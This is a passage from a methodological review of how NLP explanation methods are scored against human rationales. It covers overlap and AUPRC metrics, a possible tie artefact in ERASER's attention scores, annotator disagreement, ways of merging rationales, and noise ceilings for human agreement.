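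IOU and token F1 have chance levels too. Choosing four tokens at random from the film sentence would give an average token F1 of 0.31 and an average IOU of 0.20. Highlighting the entire sentence scores higher, with a token F1 of 0.47 and an IOU of 0.31, because recall is perfect and precision is 4/13. In general, if a person marks a share s of a text, highlighting everything gives an IOU of s.

Heyen and colleagues applied LIME to four versions of a language model, with between 22 and 304 million parameters, and found that IOU barely changed with size. Their scores on CoS-E are a weak basis for conclusions about model size, however. All four models scored between 0.230 and 0.235, but the human rationales in CoS-E cover 26% of the text on average, so highlighting every token would score higher, at about 0.26. LIME does beat a random selection of the same length on CoS-E, which would score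 roughly 0.15, and on e-SNLI it also beats highlighting everything (0.254 to 0.282, against 0.19).

### A possible artefact in the ERASER scores

On Evidence Inference, DeYoung and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.506 for attention weights, compared with 0.016 for gradients and 0.014 for LIME, both no better than chance. The model that produced the attention weights is poor, with an F1 score of 0.429 on a task with three possible answers. Yet at face value, its attention is very good at finding the few relevant snippets in medical articles of nearly 5,000 tokens.

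There is a duller explanation. Suppose that all the attention weights in a document are equal. No threshold can then separate the tokens, so the method selects either all of them or none. Selecting all of them gives a recall of 1 and a precision of s, the share that people marked. The curve has just one other point, the conventional starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. The trapezoidal rule joins the two with a straight line, and the area under it is

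AUPRC = (1 + s) / 2

At a share of 0.014, this comes to 0.507, almost exactly the reported score. The step rule would give 0.014 for the same weights.

ferret's code for AUPRC credits ERASER and works in this way. It calls a standard function that adds the starting point, and then applies the trapezoidal rule. If DeYoung and colleagues did the same, tied scores would account for the result. Attention weights sum to 1, so in a document of 4,761 tokens the average weight is about 0.0002. Nearly uniform weights could become ties after rounding.

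BoolQ fits the same pattern, though less exactly. The formula predicts 0.536 and attention's score is 0.525, a gap that could be due to a few documents whose weights were not tied. These are the two datasets whose texts were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older kind of model for both. On four of the other five datasets, attention's score is far from the formula's prediction. The exception is CoS-E, where the formula predicts 0.64 and attention's score is 0.606, barely above the random baseline.

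The faithfulness scores are consistent with this. On Evidence Inference, attention has a comprehensiveness of −0.002 and a sufficiency of −0.023, compared with −0.001 and −0.026 for random scores. Deleting the tokens that attention ranks highest affects the model no more than deleting random tokens. Attention could agree well with people and still be irrelevant to the model, but uninformative weights would explain both results.

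This is an inference from published averages and another library's code, and only the original attention weights could confirm it. If it is right, the scores of 0.506 and 0.525 aren't evidence of plausibility. Attention has the highest AUPRC on five of the seven datasets, and without the two datasets that produced these scores, it would lead on three of the remaining five.

Ties can also arise in ordinary use. ferret's code includes an option, credited there to HateXplain, that sets all negative scores to zero before computing AUPRC. If a method gives only "dull" a positive score in the film sentence, this option leaves the other 12 tokens tied at zero. The method has found only one of the four human tokens, but its AUPRC under the trapezoidal rule is 0.74, not far below the 0.84 of the full ranking. The step rule gives 0.48.

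For a post with HateXplain's average share of marked tokens, about 23%, an explanation that gives every token the same score would get an AUPRC of 0.62 under the trapezoidal rule. Mathew and colleagues report several AUPRC scores between 0.60 and 0.65. The explanations behind those scores do contain information, since deleting their top tokens clearly lowers the models' confidence. But if the scores were calculated with the trapezoidal rule, even 0.65 is only slightly better than the result for tied scores, which would be 0.23 under the step rule. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the step rule or breaking ties at random.

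### Choices that move the score

As with the classes in e-SNLI, a fixed k can penalise even a perfect ranking. With k = 5, its IOU can't exceed 0.5 if the person marked fewer than three tokens or more than nine. Heyen and colleagues find that the share of marked tokens in e-SNLI varies widely, with a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.193.

The number of tokens kept also depends on whether k is a fixed number or a share of the text. Keeping 26% of the tokens means about 3 in the film sentence and 13 in a text of 50 tokens, whereas a fixed k of 5 means 5 in both. EvalxNLP also requires each kept token to have a positive influence, so a method that gives few positive scores may end up with fewer than k tokens.

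Researchers also have to decide how to combine results across texts. The film sentence has a token F1 of 0.67. If a person marked 40 tokens in a longer text and all five of the method's picks are among them, that text has a token F1 of 0.22. Averaging the two scores gives 0.44, but pooling all the tokens first gives 0.30, because the longer rationale then counts for more. ferret offers both options and averages by default.

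Empty rationales need their own rule. If neither the person nor the method marks anything, ferret returns an IOU of 0, the same as for complete disagreement. This doesn't matter if every text has a human rationale, but it would make no sense for harmless comments with nothing to highlight.

#### Pieces of words and punctuation

People mark whole words, but a language model may split a word into pieces. The researcher can average or add the pieces' scores to get one score for the word. Suppose the model splits "painfully" into three pieces that each score 0.07. Averaging leaves the word in sixth place, while adding gives it 0.21 and moves it up to third, ahead of "good". With adding, the method's rationale at k = 5 includes all four human tokens, and its IOU rises from 0.50 to 0.80, although the model and the person's markings are the same.

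Some researchers might instead copy the person's mark onto every piece. The human rationale would then have six tokens rather than four, and missing "painfully" would count as three missed tokens instead of one. With the top four picks, token F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.60.

Punctuation can lower scores in a similar way. An annotator who drags the mouse across "dull, painfully slow" also marks the comma. This merges two human spans into one of four tokens, and neither "dull" nor "slow film" covers more than half of it. With the method's five tokens, span IOU F1 falls from 0.57 to 0.33. Token F1 falls much less, from 0.67 to 0.60.

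#### Sentences or tokens

Attribution methods usually score tokens, but in FEVER people marked whole sentences, so the human rationale includes every "the" and "of". The average piece of evidence is about 30 tokens long. If a method highlights only the five informative words in a sentence of that length, its precision is perfect but its recall is 5/30, so its token F1 is 0.29 and its IOU is 0.17. These scores are low even though a reader might well prefer those five words to the whole sentence.

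The reverse happens when a method highlights sentences and people marked phrases. Sentences in Movie Reviews average 21 tokens. The marked phrases in the original validation set average 6.6 tokens, so even a method that highlights the right sentence has an IOU of about 0.31. In the thorough re-annotation, the phrases average 12.8 tokens, so the same highlight has an IOU of 0.61 and counts as a match.

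DeYoung and colleagues tested a pipeline of two BERT models that can select only whole sentences. Its token F1 is 0.812 on FEVER and 0.145 on Movie Reviews. At least part of that gap must come from the size of the units, though the tasks differ in other ways too. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that models need to learn to select passages of the right length for each task.

#### Synonyms and repeated evidence

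All of these measures compare positions in a text, not meanings. *Disagreeing Rationales* lists this as a weakness of hard overlap scores, which miss semantic equivalence. AUPRC has the same weakness because it scores a ranking against the particular tokens that people marked. Suppose a longer review calls the film "dull" in its first paragraph and "tedious" in its last, and a person marks only "dull". A method that highlights only "tedious" gets an IOU and a token F1 of 0, the same scores as a method that highlights only "the".

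Repeated words, such as "great" appearing twice in a review, cause the same problem. The matching rule of DeYoung and colleagues helps only if annotators marked both occurrences, since a prediction then needs to match just one of them.

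## How far do annotators agree, and whose rationale should count?

So far, the film sentence "A dull, painfully slow film that wastes a very good cast" has had only one human rationale. Suppose three people read it and all call it negative. Anna marks "dull", "painfully", "slow" and "wastes", as in the earlier rationale. Ben marks only "dull" and "slow". Carla marks "dull" and the phrase "wastes a very good cast".

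Anna and Carla treat 7 of the 13 tokens alike, either both marking a token or both leaving it out. That is 54% agreement, but people who mark words at random also agree a good deal, mostly on tokens that neither of them marks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who marked four and six tokens at random would agree on 51% of the sentence on average, so Anna and Carla's kappa is only 0.05. Anna and Ben agree on 85% of the tokens, against 63% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two annotators at once, and works with disagreement instead:

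alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For all three people together, alpha is 0.18.

### How much agreement do researchers find?

DeYoung and colleagues report kappas for six of the seven *ERASER* datasets and call all of them substantial or better:

| Dataset | Kappa | Annotators per text | Texts | What the kappa compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.62 | 3 | 199 | Each annotator with the majority |
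| Movie Reviews | 0.71 | 2 | 96 | Each annotator with the majority |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 3 | 9,807 | Each annotator with the majority |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 2 | 100 | Research team with the existing rationales |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 2 | 99 | Research team with the existing rationales |
| FEVER | 0.85 | 2 | 24 | Research team with the existing rationales |

The first three rows compare each annotator with a majority that includes their own vote, which can raise kappa a lot. Anna, Ben and Carla have an average kappa of 0.22 with one another, but 0.59 with their own majority rationale ("dull", "slow" and "wastes"). Kappa between pairs of BoolQ annotators could therefore be much lower than the reported 0.62.

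FEVER's score of 0.85 comes from only 24 texts. Its annotators also marked whole sentences, so anyone who picks the same sentence agrees with them on about 30 tokens at once.

Agreement on hate speech looks lower. *Disagreeing Rationales* gives an alpha of 0.49 for rationales and 0.42 for labels on HateXplain. For HateBRXplain, 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians annotated by two experts, the figures are 0.62 for rationales and 0.75 for labels. Mathew and colleagues published an alpha only for HateXplain's labels (0.46), which *Learning to Explain* (2026) mistakenly quotes as agreement on rationales. *Learning to Explain* also reports an alpha of 0.84 on SST-2, but its two annotators were checking rationales written by a language model. Agreeing on whether to accept a proposed rationale is probably easier than independently choosing the same words.

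The way Mathew and colleagues collected HateXplain may have produced some of the disagreement. Three workers labelled each of about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three people then highlighted words that could justify that label. The people who highlighted words hadn't always labelled the post themselves, so some may have been justifying a label they wouldn't have chosen.

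Experts can disagree just as much. DeYoung and colleagues had medical doctors annotate Evidence Inference and expected them to agree closely, but did not collect a second set of annotations to check. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023), two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the human rights convention that the applicant said the state had violated, they predicted the outcome and marked the passages behind their prediction. Across 76 combinations of case and article, their mean kappa was 0.24, and the highest was 0.56.

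### Why rationales differ

Some annotators are careless, like the workers in Chiang and Lee's experiment who marked nothing, but carelessness doesn't explain most of the variation among annotators who take the task seriously. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected at least ten responses to each of 122 sentence pairs for natural language inference (NLI), the task in e-SNLI. Each annotator chose their own label, highlighted words and wrote an explanation. Only six of the 1,415 explanations, on three of the pairs, showed that the annotator had misread the text.

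Other disagreements are about where a highlight should end. Carla and Anna marked the same complaint, but Carla highlighted "wastes a very good cast" and Anna only "wastes". If Carla had marked only the verb, her kappa with Anna would have been 0.58 instead of 0.05. The two legal specialists also differed in how much they marked, averaging 485 and 373 words per combination of case and article.

Xu and colleagues attribute most of the specialists' disagreement to missing legal context. For example, the specialists knew that the case concerned Article 6 of the convention, but not which of the article's several parts. They also didn't know which allegations were the main ones. Better guidelines could remove some of this disagreement, but probably not all of it, because the convention is abstract enough to support more than one line of legal argument.

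Annotators can also pick different evidence that is equally good. Ben leaves out "wastes", but "dull" and "slow" are enough to justify calling the film sentence negative. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) gives the example of a CoS-E question, "Where would you find people standing in a line outside?" Two people might both answer "bus depot", one because of "people standing" and the other because of "a line outside".

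Finally, people's values differ. *Disagreeing Rationales* discusses a HateXplain post that insults supporters of illegal immigration and of refugees from Islamic cultures. Two annotators called it hate speech and marked words such as "illegal", "immigration" and "islamic", but not "idiot". The third called it offensive and marked "idiot", "refugees" and "culture". They seem to disagree about whether the post attacks a group of people or insults political opponents, and more careful highlighting would not resolve that disagreement.

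### Same label for different reasons, and the reverse

In one pair that Jiang and colleagues studied, the first speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator called this a contradiction because the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. Another also called it a contradiction, but reasoned that someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. A third chose "neutral" because the same person could complain about both seasons.

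Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases in which people gave the same label for very different reasons, in about 13% of the pairs. *LiTEx* (2025), which sorts written explanations into eight types of reasoning, examined 1,002 e-SNLI pairs with three explanations each and found more than one type of reasoning for the same label in 613 (61%). The two rates are not directly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues counted only explanations that focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions, whereas *LiTEx* counts any difference in type, and some of its types are similar.

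Highlights can hide these differences. In an example from *LiTEx*, two annotators highlight the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", so their kappa would be perfect. But one explains that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. In another example, annotators highlight different words but give essentially the same explanation. Agreement on tokens can therefore overstate or understate agreement on reasons.

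People can also reason alike but choose different labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a premise about an author who starts with some hunches about agency management, paired with the hypothesis that these hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators gave the same reason, that the text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". Two more chose "contradiction" because they thought an author who writes about a subject, or who offers evidence, probably has realistic ideas.

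Hong and colleagues applied the eight types of reasoning to the data from Jiang and colleagues and to a second dataset, VariErr, and compared four annotators in each. When all four chose the same label, 62% of explanation pairs in the first dataset and 76% in VariErr used the same type of reasoning. When the four were split across three labels, the figures were still 54% and 50%.

In both datasets, annotators who used the same type of reasoning agreed on the label more often than annotators who chose the same label agreed on the type of reasoning. This is partly because the type of reasoning often indicates the label. Explanations that point out missing information, for instance, mostly go with "neutral". There are also eight types of reasoning but only three labels, so annotators have more ways to differ on reasoning.

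Some of the variation comes from individual habits. One annotator relied on general knowledge about how the world works in 54% of their explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. Replacing one annotator with another could therefore shift the reference rationales in a consistent direction, not just add noise.

### Whose reasons do models match?

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked whether models agree more with some groups of people than with others. They recruited six groups, combining two age bands (under 36 and over 37) with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and white), using the US-style categories of the recruitment platform Prolific. After exclusions, 744 people annotated about ten texts each, and each text was annotated by one person from each group. The texts were 480 customer reviews from DynaSent, 263 film review sentences from SST-2 and 500 questions from CoS-E.

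Annotators chose their own labels, and the study compared rationales only where all six agreed on the label, so differences in the rationales couldn't come simply from different labels. That left 209, 152 and 161 texts. The team then fine-tuned 16 language models and explained their outputs with two attribution methods. Attention rollout combines attention weights across a model's layers, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the output back through the layers to the input tokens.

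Overall, the models agreed best with older annotators, white annotators or both. On the two sentiment datasets, LRP's highlights matched older annotators better than younger ones within every ethnic group, except on SST-2, where they matched young white annotators better than older white ones. On CoS-E, the groups hardly differed. A model's accuracy on a group's labels did not predict how well its highlights matched that group's rationales.

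However, the groups also marked different amounts of text:

| Dataset | Black, older | Black, younger | Latino, older | Latino, younger | White, older | White, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 33.7% | 32.5% | 31.5% | 29.8% | 34.7% | 29.1% |
| SST-2 | 32.1% | 25.1% | 30.7% | 27.8% | 29.1% | 32.7% |
| CoS-E | 31.9% | 32.9% | 34.1% | 32.2% | 33.3% | 33.6% |

Older annotators marked a larger share of the text than younger ones of the same ethnicity on both sentiment datasets, except for white annotators on SST-2. Agreement scores followed the same pattern, including the exception. On CoS-E, where agreement barely differed between groups, the shares were also similar.

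Longer rationales raise the token F1 that random highlights would get. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues set the number of highlighted tokens separately for each group, using its average rationale length. On SST-2, random highlights would score about 0.32 against older Black annotators and 0.25 against younger ones. The actual gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups, averaged over the 16 models with LRP, was 0.054.

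Longer rationales could thus account for much of the apparent preference for older annotators. This is not conclusive, because the shares in the table cover all the annotated texts, not only those with unanimous labels, but a chance-corrected measure could settle it. Length does not explain every difference between the groups, since young Black annotators agreed least with the other groups on DynaSent, where they marked a typical amount of text. Some of that difference may reflect individuals rather than groups, because only one person per group annotated each text.

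Larger models predicted the labels better, but their highlights tended to match people's less closely. This negative relation was significant on all three datasets with attention rollout, but only on DynaSent with LRP. On CoS-E with LRP, larger models' highlights matched people's significantly better. The gap between demographic groups was unrelated to model size. Larger models may rely on different words from people, or the two attribution methods may describe larger models less well. The scores are also low, with a mean token F1 of 0.29 for LRP. That is close to what random highlights would get, so there is little agreement to compare between models.

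### Three ways of combining annotators

Researchers usually merge the rationales of several annotators to score an explanation against them. A majority rationale contains the tokens that more than half of the annotators marked, and a union contains every token that at least one annotator marked. With graded weights, each token's weight is the share of annotators who marked it.

In this example, two methods each highlight five tokens in the film sentence. Method A picks "dull", "slow", "good", "wastes" and "film", as in the earlier example. Method B picks "dull", "painfully", "wastes", "good" and "cast". The scores below are IOU, except for graded weights, where the score is the share of the total human weight that the method's tokens cover.

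| Reference | What it contains | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | dull, slow, wastes | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Union | dull, painfully, slow, wastes, a, very, good, cast | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Graded weights | dull 1.00; slow and wastes 0.67; the other five 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Closest annotator | Anna for A, Carla for B | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Method A scores higher against the majority rationale, Method B scores higher against the union, and the two tie under graded weights. The majority rationale also matches none of the three annotators' own rationales. With two annotators, as in HateBRXplain, a majority is not well defined, because a token that only one of them marked has a share of exactly 0.5. The majority rationale then contains every token that either annotator marked if 0.5 counts, and only the tokens that both marked if it doesn't.

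Graded weights also involve choices. Mathew and colleagues average the annotators' marks and then apply a softmax, which turns numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The softmax alone would give a token that everyone marked only about 2.7 times the weight of a token that nobody marked, so they add a setting that concentrates the weight on the marked tokens and tune it on separate data.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found that training on the union of the HateXplain annotators' rationales helped models more than training on a single annotator's rationale, which might cover too little. The union isn't necessarily the better reference for scoring, though. Its extra words may help a model learn, but an explanation scored against it also gets credit for highlighting words that only one annotator considered relevant.

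### When the reference changes the winner

*Disagreeing Rationales* tests how these choices affect both training and scoring. It uses HateXplain and HateBRXplain to compare two ways of teaching BERT-based models with human rationales. Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) first trains a model to fill in hidden parts of the human rationale, then trains it to predict labels. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) trains a model on labels while pushing its attention weights towards the human rationale. The models learn from majority rationales, unions, graded weights or, as a comparison, randomly sampled tokens. The explanations are always the models' attention weights.

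These are some of the results on HateXplain. IOU F1 and token F1 use hard human rationales, and AUPRC uses graded ones:

| Model | Trained on | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | Majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.479 | 0.652 |
| MRP (KL) | Graded weights | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.513 |
| SRA | Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | 0.442 |
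| SRA | Random tokens | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| SRA (KL) | Graded weights | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 | 0.386 |

"KL" marks models that learn by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

In the first two rows, the MRP model trained on graded weights has by far the higher IOU F1, but the one trained on majority rationales has by far the higher AUPRC. Each model does better against the kind of reference it was not trained on, which suggests that the change of reference isn't the main cause. The two measures also work differently, so to isolate the effect of the reference, researchers would have to score the same explanations with one measure against several references.

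*Disagreeing Rationales* concludes that softer representations of human rationales, including graded weights, unions and random tokens, generally improve plausibility, but the evidence is mixed. On HateXplain, the best SRA model trained on these representations beats the majority-trained SRA model by 0.018 on IOU F1, 0.030 on token F1 and 0.045 on AUPRC. However, the model trained on random tokens has the highest IOU F1 of all, so the 0.018 lead is weak evidence, especially as the study used one random seed. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agree more, SRA trained on majority rationales scores best on all three measures (0.716, 0.745 and 0.831).

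SRA is the more plausible of the two families on both datasets, but which is more faithful depends on the test. SRA mostly does better on tests that delete tokens, although MRP has the highest comprehensiveness on HateXplain. MRP does better on both datasets in the soft versions of the tests, which weaken each token's numerical representation according to its attention weight rather than deleting the token.

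Across about ten configurations on HateXplain, higher AUPRC tended to go with worse soft sufficiency (a correlation of 0.57, where larger sufficiency scores are worse). On HateBRXplain, the correlation was close to zero (−0.11).

These results compare differently trained models, not different attribution methods applied to one model. MRP and SRA models may rely on different words, so the more plausible explanation in one row and the more faithful one in another can each accurately describe its own model. The comparison therefore can't show whether, for a given model, the explanation people find more plausible is the less faithful one. It also covers only attention weights.

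### One reference or several?

A single reference makes scores easy to compare, and a majority vote removes stray marks made by only one annotator, which graded weights would keep. With three annotators, a token marked by one careless click gets a weight of 0.33, the same as a token that one person marked for a good reason. And where people disagree because the instructions are vague, as the legal specialists partly did, keeping every annotator's rationale keeps the effects of those instructions in the data. Xu and colleagues call for better guidelines in such cases.

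Variation is most worth keeping when annotators really disagree. *Disagreeing Rationales* argues that imposing the majority view on hate speech could silence the people best placed to recognise its subtler forms. Merging rationales can also blend separate arguments. Graded weights show that one annotator in three marked each of the words "very", "good" and "cast", but not that the same person marked all three. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) keeps annotators separate, using a model that predicts each person's label and explanation. It treats explanations as expressions of a perspective, and notes that few datasets contain both disagreement and distinct rationales.

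Asking people to rate explanations directly wouldn't remove the disagreement. In a small study within *Disagreeing Rationales*, five people rated the plausibility of a model's highlights on a post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, and their scores ranged from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale.

For sentiment or fact checking, annotators probably disagree mostly about where a rationale starts and ends or which of several equally good pieces of evidence to mark. Comparing an explanation with the human rationale it matches best avoids penalizing it for choosing one valid reason over another, but this test is lenient and gets easier with every annotator added. For hate speech, separate scores for each annotator or group are more informative, because an explanation may convince some readers and not others. Both methods require each annotator's original marks, which researchers cannot recover from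 a majority rationale alone.

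## What is the highest score an explanation could get?

When annotators disagree, no explanation can match all of them, so a token F1 of 0.70 might be poor on one dataset and close to the best possible on another. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, a paper on software for comparing models with brain activity, defines the noise ceiling as the true model's expected score, given the noise in the data. Researchers should look for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, but they need better data if it reaches a ceiling far below 1.

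For rationales, the "true model" would be an explanation containing exactly the tokens that people in general consider reasons. Nobody knows which tokens those are, so researchers estimate the ceiling from how closely annotators agree with one another.

### Estimating the ceiling

Suppose Dana marks tokens 1, 2 and 3 of a text, Eli marks 2, 3 and 4, and Fay marks 3, 4 and 5. The majority rationale is tokens 2, 3 and 4. Eli matches it exactly and gets a token F1 of 1.00, while Dana and Fay each mark two of its three tokens and get 0.67, so the mean is 0.78. When the annotators are compared in pairs, Eli has a token F1 of 0.67 with each of the others, but Dana and Fay share only token 3 and have a token F1 of 0.33, so the mean is 0.56.

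A researcher could also compare each annotator with the other two combined, which again requires a choice between the tokens that both marked and the tokens that either marked:

| Comparison | Mean token F1 | Matches if IOU must exceed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of annotators | 0.56 | 0 of 3 |
| Each annotator against the majority | 0.78 | 1 of 3 |
| Each annotator against tokens both others marked | 0.43 | 0 of 3 |
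| Each annotator against tokens either other marked | 0.63 | 1 of 3 |

The last column is sensitive to the matching threshold, because several of these comparisons have an IOU of exactly 0.5. If 0.5 counted as a match, all three annotators would match the majority, and two of the three pairs would match.

The majority gives the highest figure partly because each annotator helped to create it. Token 2 is in the majority only because Dana and Eli both marked it, so Dana gets credit for agreeing with her own vote. Suppose three people label every token by tossing a coin, without reading the text. Their average kappa with one another is 0, but each agrees with the majority on 75% of the tokens, since a person is outvoted only when both of the others disagree with them. Chance agreement is 50%, so each person's kappa with the majority is 0.50.

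*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* estimates upper and lower bounds on the highest achievable score. The upper bound comes from comparing each person with an average that includes them, which inflates agreement. The lower bound comes from comparing each person with the average of the others, and it is too low because an average of fewer people is noisier.

A majority rationale may not match any real annotator's. *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (2024), a study of text spans marked by experts, therefore uses the best annotator for each text as a more realistic upper bound. In the example that would be Eli, with a perfect 1.00, but because the best annotator is chosen after scoring, this bound partly reflects luck.

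### Why agreement between two people is not the limit

An explanation that marks tokens 2, 3 and 4 scores 1.00 against the majority. It averages 0.78 against Dana, Eli and Fay separately, and no other selection of tokens does better. Both scores are well above the annotators' agreement with one another, which is 0.56.

Researchers have nevertheless often treated agreement between annotators as the most a model could achieve. Boguslav and Cohen traced and challenged this assumption in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested it with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labelled the same items, choosing each label at random with a probability that depended on the item. Their F1 score with each other was 0.58, but a model trained on their labels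 scored 0.67 with them. The model always gave the likelier label, so when it was compared with an annotator, only the annotator's labels varied by chance. A model loses this advantage if it has too little of the information that annotators use.

For ratings, the highest correlation that a perfect model could have with the average of k raters is

ceiling = √( k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) )

where r is the reliability of a single rating. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look in photographs, estimates r at 0.138. With 7.4 ratings per photograph, the ceiling is 0.74, so a model's correlation of 0.26 is about 35% of it. With 30 ratings per photograph, the ceiling would be 0.91.

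The choice of ceiling can greatly change how good a score looks. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses 80 people's ratings of speech in a second language. Pairs of raters have an average correlation of 0.39, individual raters have correlations of 0.57 to 0.62 with the average of all 80, and the theoretical maximum is 0.99. An automatic scorer with a correlation of 0.75 would have nearly twice the correlation between pairs of raters but would still be well below the theoretical maximum.

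### Human and model scores on ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues report human token F1 for six of their datasets. On these three, the best models trained on human rationales come fairly close to it:

| Dataset | Best trained model | Human | Model as share of human | Highlighting everything | Share after subtracting that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.812 | 0.871 | 93% | 0.355 | 89% |
| e-SNLI | 0.701 | 0.799 | 88% | 0.408 | 75% |
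| CoS-E | 0.519 | 0.654 | 79% | 0.426 | 41% |

The scores for highlighting everything are estimates from the average share of tokens that people marked.

FEVER's human score comes from only 24 texts, with a standard deviation of 0.197 between them. Its standard error is therefore about 0.04, and the true score could easily be between 0.79 and 0.95. The model may already have reached the true human score. The CoS-E figure is based on 100 texts and is also uncertain.

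The human scores aren't fully comparable either, because only the e-SNLI score comes from comparing annotators with a majority that includes their own votes. That score, 0.799, therefore probably overestimates how well one person predicts another.

Movie Reviews shows how large this effect can be. Its human token F1, from two annotators, is also 0.799, with a precision of 0.693 and a recall of 0.989. Recall that much higher than precision suggests that the "majority" contained only the tokens both annotators had marked, because each annotator would then have marked all of it. If so, the token F1 between the two annotators was at most about 0.69.

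### What dividing by the ceiling changes

Dividing by the human score makes datasets easier to compare. The model's raw score is 0.29 lower on CoS-E than on FEVER, but people also score lower on CoS-E, so the gap is only 14 percentage points when each score is expressed as a share of the human score. The ranking of methods within a dataset stays the same, because every score is divided by the same number.

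However, dividing by the human score doesn't correct for the score an explanation can get without being selective. Highlighting every token in CoS-E would score about 0.43, which is 65% of the human score. The last column of the table subtracts this baseline from both the model's score and the human score before dividing. The CoS-E model then falls from 79% to 41%, which means it covers less than half the distance between highlighting everything and human-level agreement.

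Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, which is one reason Brandl and Eberle (2024) prefer it to F1 in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They asked four language models to mark the parts of a text that supported their answers. On Climate-Fever, a set of claims about climate change with evidence from Wikipedia, the models' kappas with the human rationales were between 0.12 and 0.24. The three annotators averaged only 0.36 with one another, so the models reached between a third and two thirds of the agreement among humans.

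Even this comparison probably makes the models look better than they are, because Brandl and Eberle compared them with the annotators' combined rationale, which is less noisy than one person's, and only on statements that the models had classified correctly.

The two scores must also use the same measure. Dividing the best HateXplain token F1 in *Disagreeing Rationales* by the annotators' alpha would give the model a meaningless 139% of human agreement, because only alpha corrects for chance.

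*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with maps of the image regions that people had selected as important. The researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves, whose maps had an average correlation of 0.66. They then divided each network's correlation with the human maps by this figure, and the best network reached 38%.

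Fel and colleagues then tested the average of all the human maps, which mostly highlights the centre and is the same for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks predicted what people would select better than this average map did. A score given as a percentage of human agreement doesn't show whether a network beats such a map, so researchers need to report a baseline of this kind as well as a ceiling.

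The ceiling is itself an estimate, so *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports that a classifier has reached a given share of the ceiling only if this holds under the least favourable estimate. Otherwise, it reports a range. The same rule would suit the ERASER figures.

### When a rating scale runs out

Direct ratings can reach a different limit when raters agree that almost every explanation deserves the top score. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three graduate students rated the plausibility of language models' explanations from 1 to 3. The mean was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 after training to make explanations more consistent with decisions. A mean of 2.92 implies that between 92% and 96% of the ratings were 3.

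That was enough for the study's purpose, which was to check that the training hadn't made the explanations worse. But the scores had almost no room to rise, so an improvement would have been hard to detect. The raters' high percentage agreement is also unimpressive, since two people who each gave top marks to a random 92% of explanations would agree about 85% of the time.

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) reports the full distribution of ratings for a larger set of 3,500 written explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Five people rated each explanation. By majority vote, 93% of the explanations were related to the question and answer and 6% were not. Ratings of how much new information the explanations added were far more spread out, with 30% "none", 31% "some", 35% "sufficient" and 2% "ample".

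These are the mean ratings for explanations from five sources, covering two sets of questions:

| Questions | Source of explanations | Related (0–1) | New information (0–3) | Overall (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | People (CoS-E) | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.89 |
| CommonsenseQA | People (ECQA, an improved set) | 1.00 | 1.29 | 3.05 |
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| BCOPA | People (newly written) | 1.00 | 1.94 | 4.32 |
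| BCOPA | GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 4.21 |

Relevance ratings identify the poor explanations in CoS-E but don't distinguish among the other four sources, even though their overall ratings range from 3.05 to 4.32. When Brassard and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the overall rating from the other criteria, new information accounted for 58% of the importance and relevance for 0%.

Reporting the share of ratings at the top of the scale makes the problem easy to spot. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) does this for language models' ratings of themselves. The models rated their confidence at the maximum 37.3% of the time, and their confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on tasks where the ratings varied more.

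### Scores above human agreement

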